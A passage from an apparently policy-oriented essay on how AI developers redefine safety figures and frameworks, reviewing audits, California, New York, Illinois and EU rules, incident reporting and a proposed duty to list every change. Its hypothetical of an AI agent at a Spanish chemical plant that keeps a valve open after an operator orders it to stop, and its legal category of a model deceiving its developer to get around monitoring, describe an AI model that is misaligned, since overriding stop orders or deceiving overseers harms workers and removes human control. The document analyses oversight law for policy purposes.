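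In the second case, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make but Anthropic had not yet published. METR therefore recommends the original review, which covers the report as METR received it.

One of the expected changes was to a figure from a staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

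The correction fixed the count, but METR had a more serious objection to the question. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen employees had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%. An accountant testing the survey against Anthropic's criteria would have caught the miscounted answer but might have had no reason to question the 50% cut-off.

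### Consistency without meaning

An audit against a company's own criteria shows that the company followed its definition, but not that the definition measures anything useful. An auditor who reads only the current definition also misses any earlier changes to it. If a developer stops counting partial help as harmful in March and hires its first auditor in April, the auditor can honestly certify the resulting lower rate of harmful responses.

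Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI safety is ready for auditing, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to auditing a verdict such as "the risk is low", but a weaker one to auditing a fully specified rate, which an auditor can recalculate.

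Checking consistency is also valuable because an auditor can see how staff apply a definition. An auditor who traced a sample of DXC's excluded costs back to their invoices could have discovered how loosely its staff defined merger costs, which nobody could have learned by comparing published texts. AI developers' staff could stretch the definition of a harmful answer in the same way, and only someone with access to the records would know.

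Shared criteria would answer more of the objection. The Media Rating Council's standard prevents each website from deciding what a viewable ad is, and a similar body could set the number of attempts in an attack success rate or require distress rates per user. It would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as harmful. A standard could also go out of date within months as models and misuse change, and developers on the committee would have an interest in lenient rules. Units, time windows and populations would be a sensible place to begin, because they are less contentious and can shift a figure just as much.

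Requiring the auditor to compare each figure with the last version would be quicker and cheaper. Auditors of American listed companies already have to mention a change in accounting policy in their report if it materially affects the accounts. For the harmful-answer rate, the comparison means running two classifiers on two saved samples. The opinion might then read:

> In our opinion, the rate of 0.040% for the second quarter follows version 3 of the company's definition in all material respects. The company replaced its classifier on 1 April. With the old classifier, the rate would have been 0.049%, compared with 0.050% in the first quarter.

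This would expose the false improvement without requiring the auditor to decide what "harmful" should mean. An auditor who compares the figure only with the previous version could still miss a series of small changes, so the auditor should also compare it with the first audited version. Changes made before the first audit remain hidden unless the developer kept its old records and classifiers.

The remaining option is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Meta selected EY, and Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit. A developer that can replace its auditor can look for a more agreeable one. Legally required audits, such as those Illinois will mandate from 2028, don't solve this problem if developers still hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, new ways of paying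 for audits, and a body to oversee the auditors. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers, although few organizations currently have the expertise to do the audits.

An independently appointed auditor would be freer to reject a bad definition. But if each auditor wrote its own criteria, a change of auditor could break the series just as a new classifier does. To prevent this, each new auditor would have to apply the old criteria for at least one overlap period before replacing them.

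## Meeting the legal duties that apply when a definition changes

Three American states and the European Union now regulate how large AI developers change their safety frameworks. A developer that rewrites a threshold usually has to explain the change within weeks. But it can redefine its rate of harmful answers without telling anyone, as long as the published result isn't misleading in a way the laws prohibit.

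### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text archived in AGORA, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least yearly. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

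SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban would normally cover a claim that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but not most safety figures. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover the share of ChatGPT users in distress, however many people it represents, because they are harmed individually and not in a single incident.

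New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's 30-day duty almost word for word. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation.

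The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copies the 30-day duty, but adds yearly audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its substantial compliance with the section on frameworks, which includes the 30-day duty and the ban on misleading statements. Developers must also publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. That could help outsiders compare results from one model to the next, although the law doesn't require developers to use the same measures each time.

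In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding rules, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. According to Zhu, the Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, write a changelog of how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, within five business days. The public may see less than the regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, commits the developer to publishing only summaries of its framework, "as necessary".

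| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the framework duties | Large frontier developers | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
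| After a material change | New text and justification within 30 days | The same | The same | Changelog with every update; copy to the AI Office in five business days |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate limits for first and later violations | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

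The American penalties are small for these companies. With annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.5 billion, but the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act, and a poor changelog might not be one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in California and New York, but the main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

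There is little enforcement to learn from yet. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't in force, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers for only four months. In California, only the attorney general can sue. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what a case might involve. A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for that model. The good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it just because it sincerely read the wording differently.

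### A justification without a list of changes

A developer can justify a revision without disclosing much about it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework closely follows the wording of SB 53 but also includes a changelog, which the law doesn't require. According to the entries Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from that reason which tiers changed or whether they became easier to reach.

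The entry for 24 July covers the threshold for automated research. Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold to match the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not mention that the policy's new wording was harder to meet. The policy had changed on 8 July, so Anthropic apparently had two definitions of the threshold for 16 days. That period includes 15 July, the date its August risk report describes.

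Having two documents also makes it harder to tell which changes the law covers. A developer might treat its compliance document as the legal framework and its better-known safety policy as voluntary. If a regulator accepted that, the developer could move a commitment from one to the other, or weaken it in the policy alone, and argue that the 30-day duty didn't apply. Zhu found eight commitments that had moved to another document or to a list of recommendations. Six of these moves counted as silent under the strict reading.

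The state laws leave another gap because they require a justification only when a developer materially modifies its framework, whereas Zhu looks at whether an edit changes an individual commitment. A developer could make ten small changes over a year and argue that none of them materially modified the whole framework.

Even a justification published within the 30-day deadline can come too late. Suppose a developer loosens a threshold on 1 June, announces on 10 June that its new model hasn't reached the threshold, and publishes the new wording on 30 June. For almost three weeks, readers would have judged the announcement by the old definition.

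The rules on figures are even weaker. When a large developer releases a model in California or New York, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Neither law requires it to reuse the previous model's test, rescore an older model or mention that the test has changed.

### How the laws count incidents

Incident counts are the closest thing to a safety figure that these laws define. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

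- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

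The whistleblower section of California's law has a second, broader definition, under which the theft of weights counts even if it only damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but developers report under the narrower one.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm it causes, so an incident can qualify even if nobody lost control of the model. The definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count.

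Suppose that on 28 December 2027 an AI agent is running equipment at a chemical plant in Spain. An operator orders it to stop, but the agent keeps a valve open. One worker suffers minor burns, and the damage to the plant comes to €40 million. The developer also sells the model in New York, so RAISE applies to the model even though the accident happened abroad.

The accident counts under all four sets of rules, but for different reasons. In the American states, it counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and the €40 million does not matter because it is far below $1 billion. In the EU, the burns are probably too minor to count, but the damage to the plant is serious harm to property.

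The deadlines also differ. The developer learns on 28 December that its model was involved. On 3 January, it finds logs suggesting that the agent ignored the order, and on 10 January its investigators confirm this.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Reasonable belief, on 3 January | 6 January |
| New York | Reasonable belief, on 3 January, or a determination, on 10 January | 6 or 13 January |
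| EU Code | Knowing that the model was involved, on 28 December | 12 January |
| California | "Discovering" the incident, on 3 or 10 January | 18 or 25 January |

New York's law gives both starting points but doesn't specify which applies when they differ. A cautious developer would use the earlier date. All three state laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example if the valve were still leaking toxic gas.

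Small changes to the facts would put the accident on some lists and not others.

| Version of the accident | American states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the order; minor burns and €40 million in damage | Counts | Counts |
| Agent ignores the order; minor burns only | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Agent ignores the order; €40 million in damage only | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Agent obeys every order, but its bad advice kills a worker | Doesn't count | Counts |

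A developer that had all four accidents in a year would report two in each American state and three in the EU, with only one accident on both lists. The American count depends on how the developer interprets "loss of control", which the state laws don't define. If the developer decided that the phrase covers only models that escape from its own computers, the count would fall from two to zero.

The published totals will differ in timing as well. California's emergency services office will publish yearly reports starting in January 2027, New York's office in January 2028 and Illinois's emergency agency in January 2029. Each report will cover the incidents officials have reviewed since the last one. The accident at the plant happened in 2027, but officials wouldn't review it until 2028, so it would first appear in the January 2029 reports. The individual incident reports are exempt from public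 records laws, so outsiders can't regroup them by date.

A future federal rule could break the series again. All three states can recognize a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to theirs or stricter, and California and New York would let developers follow it instead. If the federal rule also covered accidents that damaged only property, a developer that switched to it would report more incidents even if it had no more accidents than before.

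### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment and state whether each change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. A developer that loosened a threshold would have to call this a weakening and explain why it made the change.

A redline wouldn't fully satisfy this duty, though Zhu thinks it would do so automatically. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, showed all five material changes but not the direction of two of them. Zhu also warns that a developer could comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. A list and a redline work better together because readers can check the list against the redline for omissions.

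Zhu's proposal covers commitments in frameworks. The following draft extends it to metric specifications.

> **(a)** A large frontier developer that materially changes a commitment in a published safety policy, or the specification of a published safety figure, shall publish a list of every material change within 30 days, or earlier if it relies on the change in a public statement. **(b)** For each change, the list shall give the old and new wording, the reason and the effective date. For a commitment, it shall state whether the change strengthens, weakens, removes or moves it. For a figure, it shall give the latest value under both specifications. **(c)** A change to a commitment is material if it changes the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosures or consequences. A change to a specification is material if, together with other changes in the past 12 months,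 it moves the figure by at least 5% or changes whether a model meets a threshold. Stopping publication of a figure is also material. **(d)** A developer may withhold wording that would reveal a trade secret or help someone evade a safeguard, but it shall give the full wording to the regulator and publish the direction and size of the change. **(e)** A developer is not liable for publishing a wrong figure if it calculated the figure in good faith under a written specification and publicly corrected it within ten business days of discovering the error.

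Under this clause, Anthropic's July entry might have read: "Weakened: a doubling must now also hold relative to our fastest past pace, so the threshold is harder to reach." Anthropic would also have had to publish the entry before relying on the new wording in its August risk report.

Paragraph (b) requires both values because stating only the direction of a figure's change can be trivial or misleading. "Lowers the harm rate" could mean a drop of 1% or 50%. Paragraph (a) covers any published safety policy, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by moving a commitment from one document to another.

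Regulators could check some of these lists without new powers. As Zhu notes, the AI Office already receives every signatory's updates, so it can compare the versions itself and count the changes each changelog omits. The Illinois legislature could put the clause in the section that auditors already cover, which would require them to compare the current framework with the old version.

### Cost and trade secrets

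Listing changes to a framework takes little work. The eight revisions with a published account averaged 49 material changes, which would take one person about three days to list at half an hour per change. The redline for Anthropic's smaller revision had 15 edits, only nine of which contributed to the five material changes. Lawyers would add to the cost, because a regulator could challenge every line in the list.

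Changes to figures take more work because the developer has to calculate the result twice. Rerunning a classifier on a saved sample is easy, but some tests require an agent to work for hours. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) acknowledges that complex tests of AI research ability are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. It suggests reporting such scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A law could similarly let developers recalculate one recent model's score instead of the whole series. The draft's 5% limit also exempts minor fixes, although a developer has to estimate a change's effect to know that it is minor.

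Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold a figure's unit or time window, but a stronger one to withhold how a company uses models in its own research. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing high-level summaries of sensitive information and giving the details to regulators or to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest delaying publication, as developers have done with information about how their models are related.

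High-level summaries do little to prevent definitional drift, however, because a line such as "We improved our classifier" would qualify as one. The draft therefore lets a developer withhold the wording of a new definition but requires it to disclose the effect of the change. SB 53 already has a similar rule for redactions, under which a developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But with confidential reporting, the public has to rely on the regulator to notice a misleading definition, and the regulator may not have enough staff to do so.

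### Whether strict duties reduce disclosure

A more serious objection is that developers would respond by promising and publishing less. Existing laws already create this incentive. If a developer's framework promises to block 99% of dangerous requests and its new model's safeguards block only 98.6%, California could fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A developer that had promised only "robust safeguards" would be much harder to fine. The first developer could also avoid the fine by lowering its promise to 98% before the release and publishing a justification.

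Some recent changes fit this prediction. In February 2026, Microsoft moved its framework discussions from every six months to at least every twelve months, and said in its changelog that this was to align "with regulatory obligations". The legal minimum in California and the EU is once a year, so it seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect.

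But developers were already making their promises vaguer without this pressure. Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its research threshold a week before California's governor signed the law. Zhu also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined, while most of these disclosures were voluntary. Avoiding regulation therefore wouldn't necessarily preserve the disclosures.

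Zhu's data don't show a general retreat from commitments either. Developers added 52 commitments in the six revisions before SB 53 took effect and 121 in the six after it. Meta added 57 of the 121. Some of these additions may just repeat what the law requires, and a long list of vague commitments can be less useful than one precise threshold. This evidence doesn't test the enumeration duty directly, and it concerns frameworks, not figures. The effect on figures could well be worse, because developers don't have to publish most of them.

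The draft reduces developers' incentive to disclose less by requiring them to announce when they drop a figure and by protecting them from penalties when they quickly correct an honest mistake. SB 53's good-faith exemption already protects many honest mistakes, but it depends on whether the statement was reasonable and doesn't mention corrections. The draft's safe harbor would give developers a clear deadline for correcting a figure and a reason to meet it. It wouldn't protect a developer that knew the figure was wrong when it published it, or one that found an error and waited a year to correct it.

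These provisions can't stop a developer from writing vaguely. A bill introduced in May would address this more directly (New York State Senate, 2026). An outside verifier would report each year on where a developer's framework needs to be clearer and more detailed for anyone to assess compliance. The verifier would also check whether the developer's public statements were inconsistent with the findings. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

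### Whether it is too early for standards

The enumeration duty would let a developer replace a safety test whenever it liked, provided it disclosed the effect. There is a good argument against writing metrics into statutes instead, because safety tests change quickly and a law that required one definition of "harmful" could force developers to keep using a test that every model passes. However, two developers could both comply with the enumeration duty and still publish figures that nobody can compare.

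The 5% limit and the list of what makes a change material are standards too, and they may turn out to be wrong. A regulator can revise such details faster than a legislature. New York's office already has the power to consider additional publication requirements, so it could try the duty on frameworks and catastrophic-risk assessments without a new law. Extending it to distress rates and most refusal rates would probably still require one, because RAISE, like SB 53, is about catastrophic risk.

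California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who meets each definition. The law does not require this review for "critical safety incident", although changing that definition would alter the state's yearly count of these incidents.
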